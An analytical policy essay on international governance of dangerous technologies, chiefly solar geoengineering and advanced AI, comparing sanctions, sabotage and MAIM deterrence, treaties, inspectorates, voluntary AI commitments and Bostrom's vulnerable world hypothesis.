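Satellite photographs show data centres under construction, along with their cooling equipment and power lines. Customs and company records give some idea of how many chips are inside. Analysts can use this evidence to estimate how much computing a developer could do, but a data centre used to train a dangerous model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. Outsiders usually overestimated the computing behind Anthropic's models, even though Anthropic is one of the most closely watched companies in the world.

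Arms inspectors have had better tools for checking missiles than are available for checking AI models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. There is no comparable way to measure what an AI model will do. Researchers are learning to interpret models' inner workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

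The release of an open-weight model is easy to notice, since the developer usually announces it and anyone can test it. It is much harder to track what people do with their copies. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic could detect this because Claude ran on the company's servers. If the hackers had downloaded an open model and run it themselves, only they would have had records of its use, and investigators would have had to start from the victims' computers.

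### Deciding on incomplete evidence

On 22 September 1979 an American satellite designed to detect nuclear tests recorded a double flash, the typical sign of a nuclear explosion, over the ocean far south of Africa. A White House panel concluded that the flash probably did not come from a nuclear explosion. Many intelligence officials disagreed and suspected Israel or South Africa. President Carter's government accused nobody, and no country has admitted to carrying out a test there.

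The satellite worked as intended, but the evidence was too weak to act on. Governments could prepare for such cases by agreeing in advance how much evidence each response requires. Asking another country for an explanation requires very little evidence, because an innocent country loses almost nothing by answering, whereas bombing its airfields would require near certainty.

### Protest and compensation

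Protest takes little effort and has some legal value, because a government that stays silent may later seem to have accepted what happened. It works best on actors that need a good reputation. In 1995 France announced up to eight nuclear tests in the Pacific. After boycotts of French products and riots in Tahiti, it stopped at six and signed the treaty banning all such tests. The protests may have shortened the series, though France had always planned to finish in 1996. A start-up that depends on publicity might welcome the attention. The main risk of escalation is that leaders find it harder to back down after accusing a rival in public.

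A country that wants compensation must usually show that another state broke a legal duty and caused a measurable loss. Costa Rica did so after Nicaragua dug channels through a Costa Rican wetland. In 2018 the International Court of Justice awarded it compensation, the court's first award for environmental damage, and Nicaragua paid within weeks. But Costa Rica received only about $379,000 of the $6.7 million it had asked for, even though experts could visit the site and count the felled trees.

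Iraq made the largest compensation payments, for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait. The UN Security Council held Iraq liable and took a share of its oil revenue, and by 2022 Iraq had paid $52.4 billion. Iraq had lost the war, and no permanent member of the Council had vetoed the plan. If the United States or China were the deployer, it would not have lost a war and would veto a similar plan.

Even good evidence of the cause may not be enough to hold those responsible to account. In 2010 sewage from a camp of UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed about 10,000 people. Genetic tests matched the bacteria to a strain from Nepal, the peacekeepers' home country. The UN claimed legal immunity, American courts dismissed the victims' case, and the UN did not apologise for its role until 2016.

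The prospect of a legal claim may deter a company with assets or a state that respects courts, but a small firm can go bankrupt before it has to pay. Claims seldom lead to violence, but they give a deployer a reason to hide its data, which would make the cause of any harm even harder to establish.

### Sanctions and lawful countermeasures

Sanctions put more pressure on a government and do not need a court. The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied about 200 episodes since the First World War and judged that sanctions had contributed to at least partial success in about a third. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition of their work and accepted only five. Sanctions would probably have the most effect on a middle power, such as India, that trades heavily with its opponents. The two states that could sustain a planet-wide aerosol programme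 could both retaliate. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth metals and magnets that foreign car makers needed.

Some unfriendly acts are always lawful, such as ending aid or expelling diplomats. A countermeasure, by contrast, would be illegal if the other state had not broken the law first. An injured state may suspend a duty it owes the offender, for example under a trade or aviation agreement, but only to make the offender comply. It must normally offer to negotiate and ask the offender to stop. The measure may not involve force, and it must be proportionate to the injury and as reversible as possible.

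A country harmed by an aerosol programme could close its airports to the deployer's airlines. The United States took a similar approach in 1978, preparing to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles after France stopped Pan Am, an American airline, from switching passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris. The two governments agreed to arbitration, and the tribunal found that the American threat had not been clearly disproportionate.

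Countermeasures suit disputes between states that have many agreements to suspend. States cannot take them against a company, though a state that failed in its due diligence over the company could face them. Lawyers disagree about whether states that have suffered no harm may take countermeasures too. Mistakes can lead to escalation. If the deploying state had broken no law, the state that retaliated has broken the law itself, and the deploying state may take lawful countermeasures in response.

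### Counter-geoengineering

A government could also try to cancel the cooling by neutralising the particles or releasing a warming gas. Either might deter a state that wants a cooler climate and believes its opponent would persist, but neither would deter a deployer that mainly wanted publicity. In an experiment by Abatayo and colleagues, earnings collapsed once teams could undo each other's efforts, which suggests that such a contest could go very badly.

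Releasing a warming gas would also be a poor way to reverse drought. Aerosol cooling reduces average rainfall more than an equal amount of greenhouse warming restores it. A country that released methane to restore its rainfall could return the planet to its old temperature but leave it drier than it was before the aerosols. The methane would affect every other country, including those with no part in the dispute, so releasing it would be hard to defend as a lawful countermeasure.

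Methane also stays in the air for about a decade, much longer than the particles do. If the deployer gave up, the particles would disappear first, and the world would get both the warming they had masked and the warming from the methane.

### Sabotage

Sabotage can delay a programme without open war, but the delay may be short. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger nuclear programme in secret. An attack may therefore persuade a government that it needs the technology more than it had thought.

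Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that if one state made an aggressive bid to be the first with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project to prevent it from dominating them. They think the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The possible steps range from spying to covert interference with training, cyberattacks and finally physical attacks on data centres. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to talk to each other, watch each other's progress and build data centres far from cities.

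The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after being attacked. A nuclear power could wait to be attacked before retaliating, but a government relying on MAIM has to act before its rival succeeds, when it is least sure what the rival is doing.

Suppose that a rival's success would harm a government 100 times as much as carrying out a sabotage attack would, and that an attack has an even chance of working. If p is the probability that the rival is about to succeed, attacking seems worthwhile whenever 0.5 × p × 100 is greater than 1, which means whenever p exceeds 2 per cent. With stakes that high, a government might attack a project that was almost certainly harmless. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the related criticism that huge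 stakes and uncertainty would make deterrence volatile.

Its other objections are that nobody has defined a clear line a project must not cross, that outsiders could not monitor one, and that sabotage may not stop progress for long. Wildeford is similarly sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that chips, computing and data centres reveal less about a rival's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues assume. The overestimates of Anthropic's computing support this argument.

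Security is another difficulty because, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a project's security would have to be strong enough to keep its models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to see its progress and sabotage it. Developers are unlikely to reach that level of security by accident, and no government will deliberately leave its own laboratories open to foreign spies.

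*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. It argues that the impulse to sabotage will exist anyway, and that the choice is whether to make it more stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, noting that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation. But it argues that deterrence works only if the important actors already believe in it, and that better chips and methods will probably make any deterrence regime temporary.

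Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a prediction than as a safeguard. Governments that feared a rival's AI project would probably consider sabotaging it, so it makes sense for them to set up ways of talking before a crisis. But they would be unwise to rely on MAIM for their safety while they disagree about what would justify an attack and cannot see one another's work.

### Actors that threats cannot reach

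All of these threats work best on an identifiable state, because it has territory, trade and leaders who want to stay in power, and it will still exist when the penalty is imposed. An anonymous attacker can expect to escape punishment, as the sender of the anthrax letters did for seven years. Penalties also threaten little that matters to members of a sect who expect to die or want the world to end.

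Threats of punishment also do little to prevent accidents. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died after catching smallpox in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory. Nobody had intended to infect her, so nobody had weighed the likely punishment. The risk of a fine or a lawsuit can encourage a laboratory to take more care, but inspections do that more directly. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence would be weak if extremists or rogue regimes obtained large numbers of AI chips, which is one reason they also want to control the supply.

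Stopping a deployment can itself do harm. Bombing a laboratory could release the pathogen inside it, and disabling a data centre could cut off hospitals that use the same computers. After decades of planet-wide cooling, destroying the aircraft that maintain it would risk termination shock, the rapid warming that follows when cooling stops suddenly. Opponents would do better to reduce the cooling gradually over many years, but they would need either the deployer's cooperation or their own fleet.

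## Proposed new institutions and agreements

Sanctions, sabotage and lawsuits mostly come after someone has started to deploy. Campaigners, scholars and governments have proposed agreements and institutions that would act earlier. Five questions help to compare them, each based on a weakness of existing rules:

- Does it affect states that never join?
- Does it affect companies and individuals?
- Can it act fast?
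- Can anyone verify that members are complying?
- Does it still work after a member leaves?

### A ban on solar geoengineering

In January 2022 a group of scholars called for an international Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement. More than 600 academics now support it. Governments that joined would promise to:

- stop funding development of the technology
- ban outdoor experiments
- refuse patents on it
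- never deploy it, even if someone else had developed it
- oppose efforts to make it a policy option in international bodies.

Ordinary climate research could continue.

The campaigners believe that today's institutions could not govern planet-wide cooling fairly or effectively. In a reply to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), a group led from the University of Amsterdam argues that research cannot solve this problem, because a better model of aerosols would not settle who should control the temperature or what people harmed by the cooling could do. The group also thinks developers should have to prove that the technology is safe and governable. It notes that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reversed the burden of proof in this way for environmental matters in 2025. Of the ten states that might build an aerosol fleet, only Brazil has accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the court's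 opinion has little authority over the likely deployers.

The proposed ban's best feature is that it covers preparation as well as flights. A party that left would have no fleet or tested equipment, so it would need perhaps twenty years to prepare to cool the whole planet.

The promise to refuse patents would not by itself prevent a technology from being used. Stardust intends to patent its particles, according to *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025). A country that refused the patent would deny Stardust a monopoly there, but local firms could then copy the particles freely, so the country would also need a law against using them.

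Most of the governments that favour a ban fear deployment by others. African environment ministers, for example, have called for a non-use mechanism, though no African country could build the aircraft fleet needed for deployment. If the United States and China stayed out of a ban, it would hinder them mainly by making foreign airfields and suppliers harder to find.

### Whether to ban experiments too

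UNEP's working paper of May 2026, which does not bind any government, gives the campaigners some support. De Richter (2026), in *UNEP*, posted its findings to a geoengineering mailing list. UNEP found that the models rely heavily on idealised assumptions and that most of the research took place in rich countries. It would still allow limited research, on the grounds that "precaution does not mean paralysis".

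SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts* collected several researchers' criticisms of the UNEP paper's subtitle, which says that scientific evidence does not support solar geoengineering as a viable climate solution. Kwesi Quagraine, a climate scientist in Ghana whose work the paper cites five times, said the evidence is too weak to justify deployment but does not show that the idea cannot work. He fears that if the public believes science has ruled it out, African scientists will lose the case for funding while research continues elsewhere. Joshua Horton noted that UNEP faults the technology for not addressing the cause of warming but supports adaptation, which does not address the cause either.

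A ban on outdoor experiments might also stop the wrong people. Talati describes two American projects that ended in 2024. Harvard researchers proposed releasing a few kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon, less material than an ordinary flight emits. The university appointed an independent committee to advise them. In 2021 they called off a test of the balloon equipment alone in northern Sweden after Sami leaders objected, and they later abandoned the project. In Alameda, California, a University of Washington team sprayed sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier. The team obeyed the law but did not consult residents beforehand, and the city council stopped the experiment, although independent studies had found no harm.

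Stardust released its test particles without telling the public, and nobody stopped it. Talati reports that some scientists are now considering being less open about their own work. She has a stake in the debate because she sat on Harvard's committee and runs an organisation that promotes rules for research. In February 2026, her organisation and several others launched a platform that will offer standard ways to review projects and disclose them to the public (Schonhardt and Harvey, 2026, *Geoengineering gets a road map*). Its rules will apply only to researchers who choose to use it.

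The Amsterdam group's best argument for including experiments in a ban is that research gives funders, patent holders and scientists an interest in continuing, and makes deployment seem normal. Stardust's lobbying suggests that this is a danger, but the pressure comes more from investors than from experiments that release a few kilograms of powder. A ban on deployment and commercial development, with an exception for small experiments that researchers register in advance, would avoid most of that pressure and still let scientists check the idea for flaws nobody has noticed.

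### A bargain between capable states

Horton and colleagues concluded that only the United States and China could sustain a planet-wide aerosol programme against strong opposition. If that is right, an agreement between the two governments might achieve more than a treaty signed by a hundred other countries.

Suppose two governments each judge a programme with the same errors as the actors in the earlier calculation of the unilateralist's curse. A programme with a value of −1 would go ahead 29 per cent of the time if either could act alone, but 2.5 per cent of the time if both had to agree. Requiring agreement would also block 29 per cent of programmes with a value of +1. These figures optimistically assume that both governments want what is best for the world. If they pursue geoengineering for a strategic edge, as Lazard suspects, they may be reluctant to give each other a veto.

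The United States and China have no known agreement on solar geoengineering. Their talks on AI have had modest results. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither side can verify the other's compliance. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, at talks in July 2026. American officials regard distillation as a main reason Chinese models have caught up.

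With autonomous weapons in mind, Trager suggests a different kind of bargain for technologies that powerful states refuse to give up. A few states would keep the technology, as five states keep nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would have a reason to stop it from spreading, because every new owner would reduce their advantage. Other states would go without it in return for promises of protection.

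Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that this is the only kind of multilateral arrangement for powerful military technologies with a strong historical precedent. They know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of such a technology without having a ready substitute.

The bargain works less well when small groups can use the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how researchers at a small drug company in North Carolina used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had a list of 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. A government watching for foreign weapons programmes would have had no reason to look at the company.

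It is also unclear what states capable of solar geoengineering could offer their allies. A promise not to disturb an ally's rainfall would be much harder to enforce than a promise to defend the ally against invasion, because everyone can see an invasion but it might be impossible to show what had caused a drought.

An agreement between two parties ends when either one leaves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, lapsed when the United States withdrew in 2002.

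### A standing body to watch new technologies

Governments usually start from scratch with each new technology. Trager wants them to create "highly capable, resourced, standing international bodies" to monitor technologies as they emerge and propose rules. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that Matthijs Maas and José Villalobos found 47 proposals for international AI institutions in 2023.

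A standing body's most valuable power would be to begin studies without asking permission. Switzerland twice failed to get the UN Environment Assembly to commission a study of geoengineering. A standing body with this power could have started one immediately.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board already does some of this. In a brief on solar geoengineering, it notes that no comprehensive international framework covers research or deployment, and recommends a forum for scientists and a global review of the technology. But the Board cannot make Stardust hand over data, and no government has to reply to its recommendations. The body Trager proposes would need enough standing to get the attention of heads of government, and he does not explain how it would gain that standing.

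A standing body could survive the loss of a member, though probably with less money. After the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, the organisation cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and continued to operate with fewer staff.

### International inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors then measure it, seal containers and install cameras, including at privately owned reactors. If the measurements do not match the declaration, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

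Nuclear inspections have often given warning without stopping a determined government. In 1992 inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. It expelled the inspectors ten years later and went on to test a bomb. In Iraq, however, inspectors regularly visited declared sites during the 1980s but missed a secret weapons programme, which they uncovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then developed a stricter agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but countries can refuse it.

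Similar inspectors could help monitor solar geoengineering by counting suitable aircraft, visiting airfields and checking what the planes were carrying. A gene drive would be much harder for them to find.

AI falls between the two. Inspectors could count chips in large data centres, but the falling cost of training may let developers use smaller centres. Governments would also resist inspection of military software, because a cyberweapon, unlike a missile, may become useless once the target learns how it works (Emery-Xu et al.).

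A more basic problem is that the nuclear agency mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the great powers have never accepted such intrusive inspections. They are also the most likely to deploy an aerosol fleet or build the most powerful AI, so an inspectorate that left them out would miss the most important cases.

One alternative is an international monopoly, in which a single organisation would control the most advanced work. The United States proposed this for nuclear energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union would not accept the plan's inspections and penalties. Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments should consider the idea again for AI. Monitoring could be less intrusive, presumably because any large project outside the organisation would break the rules, so inspectors would not need to determine its purpose. But governments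 would have to give up some sovereignty, and whoever controlled the organisation would have enormous power.

### What governments and companies have promised on AI

Most international commitments on AI are soft law. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), the law professor Simon Chesterman writes that governments at a 2024 UN summit had "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution. They did agree to create a scientific panel, which first met in July 2026. The panel can assess evidence, but it cannot require developers or governments to act on it.

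On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His call is not binding. Governments have been negotiating on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, so a binding treaty on AI within a year seems very unlikely, although a declaration might be possible.

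Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, two of the largest developers. The alerts could still be useful, because a company that discovered a dangerous ability in its own model could warn others to look for it in theirs.

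The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, but it sets deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. No law requires the companies to stay in the accord, but the US Federal Trade Commission can take action against businesses that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely advertised an audit might face a penalty.

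Chesterman thinks a few companies now make the most important decisions about advanced AI. At the 2024 summit, governments made commitments about their own laws but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Natorski puts more weight on governments, which still set the agenda, negotiate the texts and decide how to carry them out. Both descriptions are partly right. The United States restricted chip exports despite the industry's objections, but the next administration declined to enforce a separate January 2025 rule controlling exports of some models' parameters, and moved to repeal it.

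### The vulnerable world hypothesis

None of these proposals would reliably stop a lone person with a very dangerous technology. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) considers what would. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

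His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need materials that are hard to produce, but the physicists who first thought of a chain reaction could not have known that. If bombs had been easy to make, Bostrom argues, the usual precautions would have failed:

- Secrecy would have failed because other scientists would have made the same discovery.
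- Supply controls would have failed because glass and metal are everywhere.
- Threats of punishment would have failed because a few people do not care what happens to them.
- Caution would have failed because careful people cannot restrain reckless ones.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of world output for over ten years. Bostrom calls the present situation the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop every small group from committing a serious crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few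 would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes four kinds of danger. Individuals might gain the power to cause mass destruction. States might find that whoever attacks first wins. Millions of people might each benefit from doing something that is ruinous in total, as with a much worse form of global warming. Or somebody might cause a disaster without knowing that it was possible.

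Bostrom concludes that protection against all four would require two new powers. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop practically anyone from carrying out a highly illegal act. The second is global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate on the most serious dangers. Neither would be enough alone, because the threat could come from a hobbyist or from two governments fighting each other.

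He illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would analyse the recordings, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that, at $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He also argues that the system might have to exist before it was needed, because someone could use a dangerous discovery within days of its publication.

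Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and does not say that anyone should build the Panopticon. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance and global governance because he thinks they are well known. He suggests starting with narrower steps, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. These steps would help against the most plausible biological dangers while restricting freedom far less than the Panopticon would.

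### Objections to such strong powers

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), that he had not seen any data showing that small groups can do more harm than they used to. The post quotes Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's colleagues, who had looked for such a trend and not found a strong one. By one measure, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar spent.

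Hanson also warns that extreme cases are a poor basis for law. Unlikely disasters that stronger government would cause are as easy to imagine as ones it would prevent, but Bostrom looked only for the latter. Hanson wants better governance too, but thinks that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly.

The lack of a trend is a good reason not to build a Panopticon now, but it is weaker evidence about the future, because an easily made pandemic would appear in the data only after it had happened. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen imagines a planet covered in magnesium sand, where the air contains no oxygen and nobody has ever seen a fire. Once its inhabitants understood enough chemistry, one of them might be able to set the planet alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but he uses the example to illustrate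 that a civilisation can be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it.

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept the surveillance that Bostrom describes. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that detects catastrophic threats while guaranteeing as much freedom as people have now. This is still only an idea, but he sees a lot of room for improvement because existing surveillance systems have had little outside supervision and have rarely divided the work between organisations with different motives. He is also uneasy that answering every dangerous technology with more technology transfers power to the people who build it.

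Bostrom acknowledges the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a well-meaning government builds a surveillance system that a later one uses for oppression. This happened on a smaller scale in the Netherlands, which kept unusually thorough population records, including religion, before the Second World War. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used these records to find Jews, and about three-quarters of Dutch Jews were murdered. A worldwide system would be worse in one respect, because people would have no other country to escape to.

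Even a system run honestly would flag many innocent people. Bostrom suggests that more than one person in a million might be willing to commit mass murder whatever the punishment. If the figure were exactly one in a million, and the software wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, there would be 100 innocent suspects for every would-be mass murderer. He thinks the public might accept imprisoning that many people after several cities had been destroyed, but nobody should expect them to accept it before then.

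Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, opposes even a much weaker global authority. He calls worldwide regulation of AI "both unwise and unlikely to work", because no major power will give up a technology that its rivals may be developing. He also argues that trying to remove one danger can create others, including war. He prefers constant communication, professional standards and other soft law, and wants the United States to make sure its technology matches that of its adversaries.

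Thierer is probably right that an AI regulator with power over the United States and China is not achievable for now. But major powers have sometimes limited themselves. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it to. It already had nuclear weapons, which fits the pattern that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe. Thierer also does not address a drawback of his alternative. If every country tries to match its rivals, more of them will be able to deploy a dangerous technology alone, and a misjudgment by any one of them could lead to its use.

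### Who is left out

A bargain between the United States and China would exclude about 79 per cent of the world's people, including nearly everyone who depends on the African and Indian monsoons. Many countries are also left out of AI governance. According to Chesterman, the UN counted seven major international AI initiatives in 2024. Only the wealthy democracies of the G7 had joined all of them, and about a hundred countries had joined none.

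The Amsterdam group criticises UNEP for treating participation as consent. A government invited to a consultation can explain why it fears losing its rainfall, but attending gives it no power to stop the deployer. Similarly, the Harvard team could have consulted the Sami and flown its balloon anyway. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets a higher standard in some cases, which is free, prior and informed consent.

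It is also hard to say who speaks for the people affected. African environment ministers reject solar geoengineering, while Quagraine and other African scientists want Africa to lead research on it. Portia Adade Williams, a Ghanaian researcher who advises African climate negotiators, warns that without research and open debate the continent may have to make decisions without knowing enough. Both the ministers and the scientists are trying to keep outsiders from deciding for Africa.

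A small group of countries can write an agreement and give others a vote later. Twelve countries wrote the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and limited voting to themselves and any later member that did substantial research in Antarctica. In the 1980s, Malaysia led complaints at the UN that a rich club was running a continent that belonged to everyone. India, China and Brazil gained votes that decade by doing research. The same rule would be dangerous for solar geoengineering, because a country could earn a vote by building the means to deploy it. Basing votes on how much a deployment would affect each country would be safer.

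That would include almost every country, and if each had a veto, nothing would go ahead. Requiring a large majority instead would avoid this, but the United States and China would have to accept that they could be outvoted. They might do so in exchange for access to airfields, shared costs and less risk of retaliation.

The last row of the comparison below describes the system that Bostrom imagines, which nobody knows how to build safely.

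| Proposal | Affects states outside it? | Affects private actors? | Acts fast? | Can verify? | Survives an exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-Use Agreement** | A little, through airfields and suppliers | Through members' national laws | Years to negotiate, then automatic | Large fleets yes, small tests no | Yes, and the state that leaves starts unprepared |
| **US–China agreement on aerosols** | Strongly, through pressure on other states | If both governments police their companies | Yes, if the two agree | Large fleets yes | No |
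| **Non-proliferation bargain** | Partly, through pressure and supply controls | Poorly once small groups can use the technology | Slow to set up | Depends on the technology | Usually, but others may follow |
| **Standing body to watch technologies** | Can study them but not restrain them | Can study them but not compel them | Quick to warn, with no power to act | Only from open or volunteered information | Yes, with less money |
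| **International inspectorate** | No | Yes, in member states | Months or years | Good for equipment, poor for software and organisms | Yes, but it loses sight of the state that leaves |
| **UN scientific panel on AI** | Advice only | Advice only | Faster than a treaty | No | Yes |
| **Paris Call** | No | Only the ten companies that signed | Alerts could be quick | No common system | Yes, but it has few duties to preserve |
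| **White House accord** | No | Only companies that agreed | Deadlines within months | Outside auditors, with standards still to come | Weakly; nothing holds the other companies to it |
| **Worldwide policing and governance** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody could leave |
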